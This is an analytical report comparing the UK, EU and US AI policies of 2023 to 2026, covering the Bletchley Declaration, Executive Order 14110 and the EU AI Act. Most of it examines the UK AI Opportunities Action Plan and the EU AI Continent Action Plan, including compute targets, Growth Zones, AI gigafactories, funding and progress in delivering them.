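# The 2025 AI action plans of the UK, the EU and the US compared

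## How governments approached AI risk before 2025

The United Kingdom published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The European Commission followed with the AI Continent Action Plan in April, and the White House with America's AI Action Plan in July. All three are broad plans that treat AI mainly as a source of economic growth and national strength, with risk as a secondary concern.

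In 2023 and 2024, the UK, the EU and the US signed a joint warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The UK and the US also set up institutes to test the most capable models, and the EU passed a law on AI. These are examples of risk-focused governance, which is policy whose main aim is to identify, test for and limit harms from AI. The three governments had quite different policies at the end of 2024, and whether the 2025 plans show them backing away from risk-focused governance, and doing so together, depends on those starting points.

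### Compute and frontier models

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) calculate that the compute used for the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024, and they credit much of the progress in AI to that growth. Few companies could pay for the largest training runs, so a government could regulate only those few by setting a high enough compute threshold.

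A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. That definition shifts as the technology advances, and lawmakers wanted a numerical threshold. The EU chose 10^25 operations used in training, and the US chose 10^26, ten times as many. Either figure is only a proxy for danger. Ritchie and colleagues note that thresholds need regular adjustment, and that some newer models perform better by using more compute while they run, which a training threshold does not count. Other critics thought the whole approach would centralise power and direct effort towards speculative risks.

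### What binds and what does not

Governments used four kinds of instrument, and much of the argument over 2025 turns on the difference between them.

A law binds the people and companies it covers, and regulators and courts can enforce it. Undoing it normally takes another act of the legislature. An EU regulation is a law in this sense and applies directly in every member state.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can reach private companies only where the president uses a power that Congress has already granted, and the next president can cancel it without Congress's approval.

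At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers made a voluntary public commitment to write safety frameworks that would keep the risks from their frontier systems tolerable. A company that breaks this commitment faces no fine, but it risks its reputation and perhaps its standing with ministers.

A policy plan imposes no duties on anyone outside government, and ministers can drop any item in it. It may still matter a great deal, because funding, staff and legislation often follow.

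### Bletchley, the institute and Labour's promise

The British government was late to focus on frontier AI risk. Its white paper of March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, and ministers wrote that specific action on foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, would be premature. Viscount Camrose, a minister in that government, later accepted before a parliamentary committee that the emphasis moved to safety only after the white paper. Britain's risk-focused period was therefore short, and its 2025 plan is a much smaller retreat from the policy of early 2023 than from that of late 2024.

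In November 2023 the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, backed the resulting declaration (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies" suited to their own circumstances. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, but took on no legal duties.

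Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, or AISI, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Ritchie and colleagues it had £100 million, far more than its American and European counterparts. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test for four things:

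- capabilities that help people do harm, for instance with cyber-crime or weapons
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- the abilities that could let a system escape human control

According to its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. Developers share information with it voluntarily.

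The Labour Party, which won the UK election of July 2024, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its manifesto. The pledge appeared in the chapter on growth, *Kickstart economic growth*, which also promised to remove planning barriers to new data centres. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported that Peter Kyle, the incoming technology secretary, wanted to go further by putting the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing and legally requiring frontier companies to release their safety data.

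The wording then softened in *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), which the Prime Minister's Office published on 17 July. In it, the government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Most of the legislative promises in that text are followed by the name of a bill in brackets, but this one is not. Reuters, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), noted that ministers had stopped short of proposing any specific law. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is fear of losing investment from overseas companies, particularly American ones, that could move elsewhere. At the end of 2024, Britain had a well-funded testing body with no powers, and there was still no bill for the promised law.

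### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Most of the order assigns tasks to federal agencies, on subjects from civil rights to the job market. Its requirements for frontier developers are in Section 4.2, which relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president place demands on private industry for national defence.

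The duty fell on companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons or by evading human control. Their developers had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs)
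- how they protected the weights and the training process from attack
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour

Until the Commerce Department set replacement thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

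The order required developers to share information but not to obtain a licence, and it gave no official the power to stop a release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards, had 270 days to write guidance on testing. The White House also announced an AI Safety Institute inside that agency, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The Commerce Department has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

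President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in CounselStack's copy of the US Code. The American action plan came six months later, so it did not cause the loss of the reporting duty.

### The EU AI Act

The EU had gone furthest in law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. *AI Act enters into force* (European Commission, 2024) describes four tiers of risk. The Act bans practices in the top tier, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as AI in medical software or recruitment, must meet strict requirements on risk reduction, data quality, information for users and human oversight. Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses, including spam filters and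 video games, carry no duties.

General-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products, have separate rules outside those tiers. EU lawmakers added these rules during the negotiations and treated a training run of more than 10^25 operations as the initial sign of "systemic risk". Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it and test it adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and keep the model secure. These duties go further than Biden's order, which required companies only to disclose what they were doing about danger. Developers may show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other adequate means.

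None of this applied at once. Springlex's copy of *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) gives the original calendar:

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on unacceptable practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, supervisory bodies, most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems in listed sensitive areas |
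| 2 August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in products already under EU safety law |

The EU AI Act was the most demanding AI law in the three jurisdictions, but none of its substantive duties applied by the end of 2024. Developers whose general-purpose models were on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to make them comply. This gave lawmakers time to change the Act before its duties took effect, and in July 2026 an amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

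### Growth worries before the plans

Governments were already concerned about economic growth before 2025. The EU's most influential statement of this concern came in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness commissioned by the European Commission. Draghi argued that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution and that technology explained most of its productivity gap with the United States. He called for extra investment of €750–800 billion a year. He also blamed regulation in part, counting around 100 EU laws focused on technology, and said that overlaps between the AI Act and data protection law burdened European developers. He recommended simplifying the rules and removing the overlaps rather than abolishing the Act.

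Growth and competition were already concerns in the EU, the UK and the US before 2025. Niestadt (2025), in *EU and UK approaches to AI*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, puts the share of EU enterprises using AI in 2024 at 13.5%, against a target of 75% by 2030. In a British government survey in 2023, about 16% of businesses said they used it. Labour had promised the highest sustained growth in the G7, and in October 2024 its ministers opened a Regulatory Innovation Office to speed up approvals for new technology. In the US, a commission set up by Congress warned in 2021 that the country was not prepared to compete in the AI era, and Biden's order listed innovation and competition among its eight principles. Growth language in the 2025 plans is therefore weak evidence of a change of course, and what happened to the duties and the institutes is better evidence.

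### The legal standing of the three plans

None of the three plans is a law, and they are slightly different kinds of document. The British plan is an independent report by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had led the preparations for the Bletchley summit under Sunak. The government asked him to identify what AI could do for the country. He made 50 recommendations, but ministers are politically bound only by their separate response, which accepted almost all of them.

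The European plan is a Commission communication, a formal statement of what the Commission intends to do. The Commission can spend within its budget and propose legislation, but it cannot amend the AI Act without the Parliament and the member states. The American plan is a White House policy document. Trump called for it in a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), which also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked order. Agencies can carry out the plan only with powers and money they already have or that Congress gives them.

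On the day of publication, then, no company in any of the three places gained or lost a legal duty.

### Retreat and coordination

In this report, "retreat" means a measurable weakening of duties, safety bodies or commitments that existed or that a government had promised. Cutting a safety institute's budget or its access to models counts as retreat, but taking the word "safety" out of its name is only a change of tone. Promises count because the British government had no binding frontier AI rules to weaken, and so could not otherwise retreat. They should carry less weight than duties already in law, because a late bill may still arrive.

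Governments coordinate when they change policy by agreement or under pressure from one another. Governments that act alike for separate reasons are not coordinating, and this can easily happen when they all want to attract the same investors and are reading the same growth figures. Similar wording or close dates therefore cannot prove coordination. A signed text could, as could a documented demand from one government followed by a policy change by another. The Bletchley Declaration was coordination by agreement, in favour of paying more attention to risk. Governments can also retreat separately, so evidence that one did so doesn't establish that they coordinated.

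## The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025

Keir Starmer's government commissioned the British plan from Matt Clifford within days of winning the July 2024 election, according to Starmer's foreword to the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Ministers had therefore chosen a growth plan for AI about four months before Donald Trump won the US presidency. They also promised legislation on the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024, and they seem to have seen no conflict between that promise and the growth plan.

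Clifford's report, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK government, 2025), came out on 13 January 2025 and divides its 50 recommendations into three parts:

| Part | Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Lay the foundations | Computing infrastructure | 1–6 |
| Lay the foundations | Data | 7–13 |
| Lay the foundations | Skills and talent | 14–22 |
| Lay the foundations | Regulation, safety and assurance | 23–30 |
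| Change lives by embracing AI | Use of AI by public services and business | 31–49 |
| Secure our future with homegrown AI | National champions | 50 |

Ministers replied the same day and accepted all but a few of the recommendations in full. The exceptions included a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI and new visa routes for graduates of leading AI universities. Their only response on copyright reform was that they had launched a consultation.

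Ministers agreed to the rest of the recommendations, but their promises varied widely in strength. Clifford had asked for a ten-year commitment to invest in computing infrastructure, and ministers agreed to set out a ten-year roadmap, which commits no money. The UK government's response uses the same sentence for six recommendations on data, saying that the technology department "will explore how it will take forward this recommendation".

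### The asymmetric bet

Clifford writes that nobody can say for certain what AI will look like in ten years, but he judges that experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue. He points out that developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019.

He argues that if progress slows, Britain will still gain from using existing AI, and from better infrastructure and more skilled people. If progress continues, the countries with a stake in advanced AI will shape science, technology and work, and Britain could have no part in the decisions. He therefore thinks it is much riskier to invest too little than too much, and calls this an "asymmetric bet" that Britain must make.

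This is a reasonable way to argue when the future is so unclear, but Clifford doesn't estimate what over-investment would cost, whether in empty data centres or in public money that ministers could have spent on something else. He omits this even though he describes Britain as a medium-sized country with a tight fiscal situation. Without such an estimate, the argument supports investing more but doesn't show how much more, and it would justify a fivefold expansion of public computing about as well as a twentyfold one.

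Clifford also leaves harm from AI out of the downsides he weighs. The governments at Bletchley had worried about what the most capable models might do, whereas he worries that Britain will have too small a share in them. He wants a stake partly so that Britain can influence the safety of future systems, and he asks ministers to keep funding the AI Safety Institute. But he treats safety as something a successful AI industry would help Britain secure, and he does not consider whether building that industry might add to the danger.

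Clifford's evidence for the size of the gains is thin. He writes that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030, citing *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First about the impact of a company that sells AI. He gives neither a range nor a method for the figure. He also writes that AI assistants can free up to 20% of an employee's time and that AI can cut the time professional firms take to produce final documents by 20–80%, citing interviews with business leaders for both claims.

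By October 2026 the Treasury was citing estimates from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*, in the newspaper City AM). Compounded over ten years, that would make productivity roughly 4% to 14% higher than it would otherwise be. These are large gains, but the range is so wide that the £400 billion figure looks far more precise than the evidence allows.

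### Three kinds of compute

Clifford sorts the compute that Britain needs by who controls it:

- **Sovereign compute** belongs to the public sector, or the public sector decides who uses it. Ministers could direct it to national research priorities, and to critical services if the market failed to supply them.
- **Domestic compute** is in Britain, but private companies own and run it. Clifford expects it to bring jobs, investment and economic security.
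- **International compute** is in other countries, and British researchers reach it through agreements with like-minded governments. One route is EuroHPC, a European supercomputing partnership.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan expects sovereign compute to be the smallest of the three kinds of compute it describes, but it sets no proportions and says there is no precise way to set them.

The main sovereign resource is the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies. In early 2025 it relied on Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Clifford recommended expanding its capacity at least 20-fold by 2030, and expected better hardware to keep costs from rising nearly as much. He also wanted to appoint programme directors who could quickly give large amounts of compute to a few important projects, because he thought spreading it thinly would achieve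 little. He took the idea of programme directors from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Ministers accepted the target and promised a new supercomputer that would at least double capacity. Progress on compute is easier to measure than progress on most of the plan. The UK government's figures on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) show AI compute capacity rising from 2 exaFLOPs (2 billion billion operations per second) in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030.

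The plan's main instrument for domestic compute is the AI Growth Zone, where the government offers data centre developers faster planning approval and better access to power. Clifford reasoned that developers would invest where governments provided land and electricity quickly. The state would mostly not pay for the buildings. He suggested putting zones in places that already had energy capacity, such as former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, so that the investment would also help poorer areas.

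Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first AI Growth Zone. They planned to find a private partner to build a data centre there with 100 megawatts of capacity, growing to 500, and to test ways of reserving secure computing for the public sector. They also announced an AI Energy Council, chaired jointly by the technology and energy secretaries, to advise on where the electricity would come from.

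### Data and people

The National Data Library is a government project to make public-sector data available to researchers and AI developers. Clifford argues that data is particularly valuable when it adds new information about the world and is not already in the training sets of current models. Some of the state's scientific and public records might meet both conditions.

The Action Plan recommended that the National Data Library start with at least five high-impact datasets. For very sensitive records, it suggested that officials explore synthetic data, which imitates the patterns in real records without exposing the people in them. It also proposed that officials decide what data the state should collect in future, and offer data and compute together to attract researchers and start-ups to Britain.

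Ministers later gave the library more than £100 million, according to the UK government's progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). They and Wellcome, a health research charity, also committed up to £600 million to a service that will give researchers a single, secure point of access to health data. The closest thing to Clifford's British media dataset is the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing digitised cultural material, which was in a pilot with 12 institutions in January 2026.

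Clifford's proposals on talent included training tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030 and setting up a headhunting team inside government to recruit a few elite researchers. Ministers created the team as a growth measure and say it has also helped the AI Security Institute, the country's main AI safety body, expand to more than 100 technical staff.

### Scan, Pilot, Scale

Clifford found that public bodies already had some good uses for AI, but that these often stayed small and isolated. To fix this, he proposed a method he calls "Scan > Pilot > Scale".

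In the scanning stage, an AI lead for each of the government's five missions, its main policy goals, would look for problems that AI could solve, while a central team tracked what the technology could do. Officials would then pilot the promising ideas by building or buying quick prototypes, evaluating them and publishing the results. Clifford wanted few purchasing controls on small pilots and more as contracts grew, and he wanted the government to compensate start-ups for each round of bidding they got through.

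The AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed a central service with its own funding to help other organisations adopt successful pilots. Its example of buying at scale was the NHS's AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to twelve imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts in England.

That fund has since made the most progress. According to the UK government's progress report, AI assists with one-third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Other tools were at a much earlier stage in January 2026. Minute, which writes up meetings, was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities, and ministers hadn't yet begun school trials of AI tutoring. Figures like these show how much people use a tool but give little indication of how much time or money it saves.

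Clifford proposed less for private companies. He recommended sector champions to draw up adoption plans with industry, and support for smaller firms through local advisers and trade bodies. Ministers have since added money, including a £200 million fund for business skills and adoption (Computer Weekly, *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*, 2026).

### An AI maker, not an AI taker

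The last part of the plan contains only one recommendation, which would require the most state intervention. Clifford thinks the leading AI companies are too far ahead for private investors alone to fund a British challenger, at least for two or three years, and that national champions may be critical to Britain's economy and security by 2030. He therefore wants the government to behave more like Japan's industry ministry or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, instead of relying on the "invisible hand" of the market.

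His instrument is a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. The unit would make deals with AI companies. It could offer them:

- direct investment
- sites for data centres
- access to valuable public data
- help with recruiting people from abroad
- close work with the national security agencies

In exchange, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies govern their technology, making the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

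Clifford does not say how large a stake would bring real influence. DeepMind, one of the "local AI winners" he names, belongs to Google, so the UK can have a leading laboratory in London without controlling it.

Ministers agreed to create the unit, but in January 2025 they left direct investment out of their list of its functions. A year later they had given it up to £500 million and chosen James Wise, of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, as its chair. In June 2026 they extended this approach to chips with the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (UK government, 2026), which the then technology secretary presented as a way to deliver the ambition of Clifford's plan. The UK government's announcement, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, values the hardware plan at £1.1 billion. This includes a £150 million advance commitment to buy novel chips from start-ups and British firms, so that chip designers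 have a customer before they finish a product.

### Delivery to late 2026

By the UK government's own count, 38 of the 50 actions had been met by January 2026, though an action can be met well before anyone benefits. Ministers had designated five Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire, and credited them with £28.2 billion of investment, but said they still had to take the zones "from designation to delivery". By their figures, investors had pledged £68 billion since January 2025. The Office for National Statistics put actual investment in UK digital infrastructure at £11.2 billion in 2025, down 4% on the previous year (Stan, 2026, *UK digital infrastructure just tripled on paper, not on site*). Both figures can be right, because companies spread pledged investment over many years, but there was no sign of a boom in the first year's spending.

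Andy Burnham's government, in office by July 2026, has continued the growth programme. John Healey is now Chancellor, and Kanishka Narayan is Minister for AI and spoke for the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The growth measures in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) include another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British companies, chip design capability in Edinburgh, and an AI centre of excellence in Manchester. Larger sums in the package go to security, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute. *The Data Centre Covenant* (HM Treasury, 2026), published four days later, estimates that Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030. The covenant offers extra help, such as priority grid connections,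 to strategic data centres whose developers cover the energy costs they create, invest in the local area and meet environmental standards.

Grid connections may not be the only obstacle. *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reports a Science Works analysis which found that only 13% of planned data centre capacity was under construction and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, said that demand for UK compute might also be low. If he is right, over-building is a more serious risk than Clifford allowed. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October 2026, criticises how ministers made the policy. The group found that 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. It also found that ministers met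 only two community groups, each after deciding to put a Growth Zone in its area, and held no national consultation. The group wants a pause on new zones and AI data centres. Its count of meetings suggests that ministers heard little from people who might have told them to build less, though it can't prove that companies shaped the policy.

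## The EU AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025

The European Commission adopted its plan on 9 April 2025, three months after the British one, but much of the content was older. The Commission had announced its AI factories, which are EU-backed supercomputing centres for AI, in January 2024. Draghi's competitiveness report recommended a law on cloud computing and AI in September 2024, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI, at a summit in Paris. The April plan combined these projects into one programme and set dates for most of them.

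The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) covers five areas: computing infrastructure, data, adoption of AI in strategic sectors, skills, and regulation. On regulation, the Commission offered companies help with the AI Act and asked them what it might simplify. The Commission thought Europe had good researchers and many start-ups, more than 6,800 of them in AI, but that they had too little computing power and data, and that too few ordinary companies were using AI.

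### AI factories

An AI factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with datasets, training and technical support. Researchers, public bodies and companies can apply to use one, and start-ups and smaller firms get priority. EuroHPC runs the programme. It is the supercomputing partnership that Clifford listed as a source of international compute, and its members include the EU, its member states and several other countries, among them the UK.

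Groups of countries and research centres compete to host the AI factories. EuroHPC chose seven after a call that closed in November 2024 and six more in March 2025. The 13 factories involved 17 member states and two countries outside the EU. The European Commission put total investment in supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. EuroHPC was to buy nine new supercomputers and upgrade another, which would more than triple its computing capacity for AI. A country without its own supercomputer could open an "antenna" to give local users remote access to a factory elsewhere.

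### Gigafactories and InvestAI

The most powerful AI factories had up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. The Commission judged that the next generation of frontier models would need far more, and proposed gigafactories with over 100,000 processors each. It expected those models to move towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities on complex and varied tasks. It wanted European companies to be able to train these models in Europe.

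It planned up to five gigafactories and aimed to mobilise €20 billion for them within the €200 billion InvestAI initiative. The European Commission described how the money might fit together:

1. A consortium of companies and other partners proposes a site, a design and a budget.
2. The EU and member states pay part of the cost in direct grants, within the limits that EU law sets on state aid.
3. The consortium raises the rest from private investors.
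4. The InvestAI Facility, a fund that the Commission would design with the European Investment Bank group, takes on some of the investors' risk, for instance through guarantees.

A guarantee is a promise to cover some of the losses if a project fails. It costs the public little if the project succeeds, so a modest amount of public money can support a much larger private investment. The €20 billion and €200 billion to be "mobilised" therefore include money that the Commission hoped others would invest, and neither total shows how much the EU itself had agreed to spend.

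### The plan for cloud and data centres

Gigafactories are mainly for training very large models. Most businesses that use AI need ordinary cloud computing, in which they rent processing power from a data centre over the internet. The Commission found that Europe had much less data centre capacity than the US or China and relied heavily on foreign providers. Data centre developers often waited more than 48 months for permits and struggled to find sites and enough electricity.

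The Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and meet the needs of European businesses and public administrations by 2035. Projects that used energy and water efficiently would get simpler permitting, though the Commission said it would keep environmental safeguards. The law would also ensure that highly critical uses could run on secure EU-based cloud services, and the Commission would look into a common marketplace where smaller cloud providers could find customers.

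Tripling capacity in five to seven years requires growth of about 17% to 25% a year. A developer who applied for permits in April 2025 and waited four years could not start building until 2029, so the Commission had little chance of tripling capacity in five years unless the law passed quickly.

### Data

The Commission promised a Data Union Strategy to make more good data available to AI developers and to simplify the EU's data laws. Its main practical tool was Data Labs, a service attached to the AI factories. Each lab would pool data from factories that work in the same sector and connect it to the Common European Data Spaces, shared systems for exchanging data in fields such as health and energy. Staff could also clean datasets, produce synthetic data and help companies share data without breaking competition law.

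One reason the Commission wanted to pool data across borders is that many European languages have too little text for training large language models. In March 2025, 17 member states launched an alliance to build a common collection of language data. The Commission cited a study suggesting that removing language barriers could raise trade within the EU by up to €360 billion, though better language data would be only one step towards that.

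The British National Data Library starts with records the state already holds. The Commission holds fewer records, although it gives developers free access to images from the EU's Copernicus satellites. For health records, it depends on a regulation that sets common terms for sharing data from each member state, so its strategy focuses more on setting rules and connecting data sources than on releasing particular datasets.

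### Adoption and skills

The Commission proposed an Apply AI Strategy to raise the rate of AI adoption, which was 13.5% in 2024. The strategy would target industries where Europe was already strong, including manufacturing, cars, aerospace, pharmaceuticals and farming. It would also cover public services such as healthcare and education. For each sector, officials would ask companies what was stopping them from using AI and then choose suitable help.

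Much of that help would come from European Digital Innovation Hubs, a network of advice centres that covers 85% of European regions. The hubs were to concentrate on AI from December 2025. One of the European Commission's examples is Canmartex, a small Spanish textile firm that worked with its hub on a camera system to spot defects in knitting machinery in real time. All the Commission's examples are success stories, and it gave no estimate of how much the hubs raise adoption overall.

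The Commission also planned to put close to €700 million into generative AI projects through the GenAI4EU programme, in areas from factory production lines to medical imaging. Up to four pilots would test European generative AI in public administration. A separate body, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, would pool computing power and other resources for scientists, starting with a pilot in 2026.

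On skills, the Commission cited a survey in which only 15% of adult workers had received training in using AI tools, while 61% would need new skills to deal with AI's effects on their work. The innovation hubs would offer courses to people already in jobs. A new AI Skills Academy would train specialists, with an apprenticeship scheme, fellowships for researchers from inside and outside the EU, and support for women returning after a career break. The Commission also wanted to make it easier for skilled people from other countries to move to Europe.

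### Who has to act

The Commission could carry out little of the plan alone. Its proposed laws, including the Cloud and AI Development Act and one to set up a recruitment service called the EU Talent Pool, needed the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. National governments also run most schools and universities and control much of the planning system.

The gigafactories needed new legislation, national money and private bidders. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, a member state had to promise its support for a gigafactory on its territory before the call for bids opened. A government that had not yet passed its 2026 budget could make a provisional promise, but had to confirm it six weeks before bidding closed. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call* lists 18 member states that joined the scheme. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria are among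 the nine that did not.

### Delivery to late 2026

The Commission finished most of the main documents late, though the delays varied a good deal:

| Measure | Date in the plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apply AI Strategy | Third quarter of 2025 | Published in October 2025 |
| Data Union Strategy | Third quarter of 2025 | Published in November 2025, alongside the Digital Omnibus |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposal by the first quarter of 2026 | Proposed on 3 June 2026 |
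| Call for gigafactories | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Opened on 30 July 2026 |

The two strategies were published only slightly late, but their publication is little evidence that companies have more data or use more AI. By November 2026, EPRS had reported that firms in the media, energy, electronics, pharmaceutical and defence sectors had adopted AI. It is hard to tell how much the Apply AI Strategy contributed, since companies were also adopting AI in many places without such a strategy.

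The AI factories have gone better. By July 2026 the network had 19 sites, from Finland to Spain, according to the Associated Press article *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

#### A different way to pay for gigafactories

The gigafactory scheme changed a good deal before it reached bidders. Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, describes the new version in detail in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). A regulation adopted at the start of 2026 let the EU and member states either help pay for the computing equipment or promise to buy time on it later, and EuroHPC chose the latter.

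A consortium now has to finance its whole gigafactory, at an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion, before it receives public money. In return, governments will be customers once the machines are running. The EU can spend up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure on these purchases, and the participating states must spend at least as much as the EU. Delaying the public money protects taxpayers if a consortium never finishes its site, but it probably favours bidders who can already borrow billions.

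The Commission now wants up to seven gigafactories instead of five. Associated Press reported that all would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists three large sites with at least 100,000 processors and four medium ones with at least 75,000. If Open Future is right, four of the seven could be too small to meet the Commission's April 2025 definition of a gigafactory. The minimum for all seven would still be 600,000 processors, compared with about 500,000 for the original five.

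The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal's proposed project in the port town of Sines could receive up to €200 million of public money for computing time under the purchasing scheme, which EuroHPC would match. The head of the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce said German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy.

#### The cloud law in negotiation

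The Commission's proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up permits and grid connections in designated Data Centre Acceleration Zones. It would also set rules for public bodies that buy cloud services, with four assurance levels for a service's independence from foreign control. The Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the text in November 2026.

Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, supports the proposal but fears that fast permits inside the zones would leave useful projects elsewhere stuck in the slow system. It also thinks a few large companies could crowd out smaller ones. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents American technology companies, calls the purchasing rules discriminatory and expects them to fragment the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe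 Market Fragmentation*).

In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) argue almost the opposite. They read the proposal as treating dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem, with a threshold for the stricter rules that leaves out much of the public sector's work. They expect public bodies to keep buying largely from the same companies. The two complaints cannot both be fully right about the law's effect, and the final text may settle which is closer.

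Faster permits may also provoke opposition from people who live near the sites. AI Policy Bulletin (2026) notes that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. It published a proposal by Salvatore d'Ambrosio to give European towns a say in projects, a share of the benefits and promises they can enforce.

### The money and the timetable

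The Commission presents the gigafactories as a €30 billion programme, with €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future reports that the EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion of EU money depends on the post-2027 budget, which governments and the Parliament have not yet agreed. So only roughly €2 billion of public money is firm, or about 7% of the €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) also criticises how little of the funding is certain, and adds that the chips will come from America.

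It is also unclear who will use the machines. Governments will buy only part of the computing time, and consortia must show that they can find other customers. The tender allows these customers to include "hyperscalers", large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Open Future points out that the EU is building gigafactories partly to depend less on those companies, yet may need their business to make the sites profitable. This seems the most serious objection to the design, because a bigger EU budget would remove it only if governments also bought much more of the computing time.

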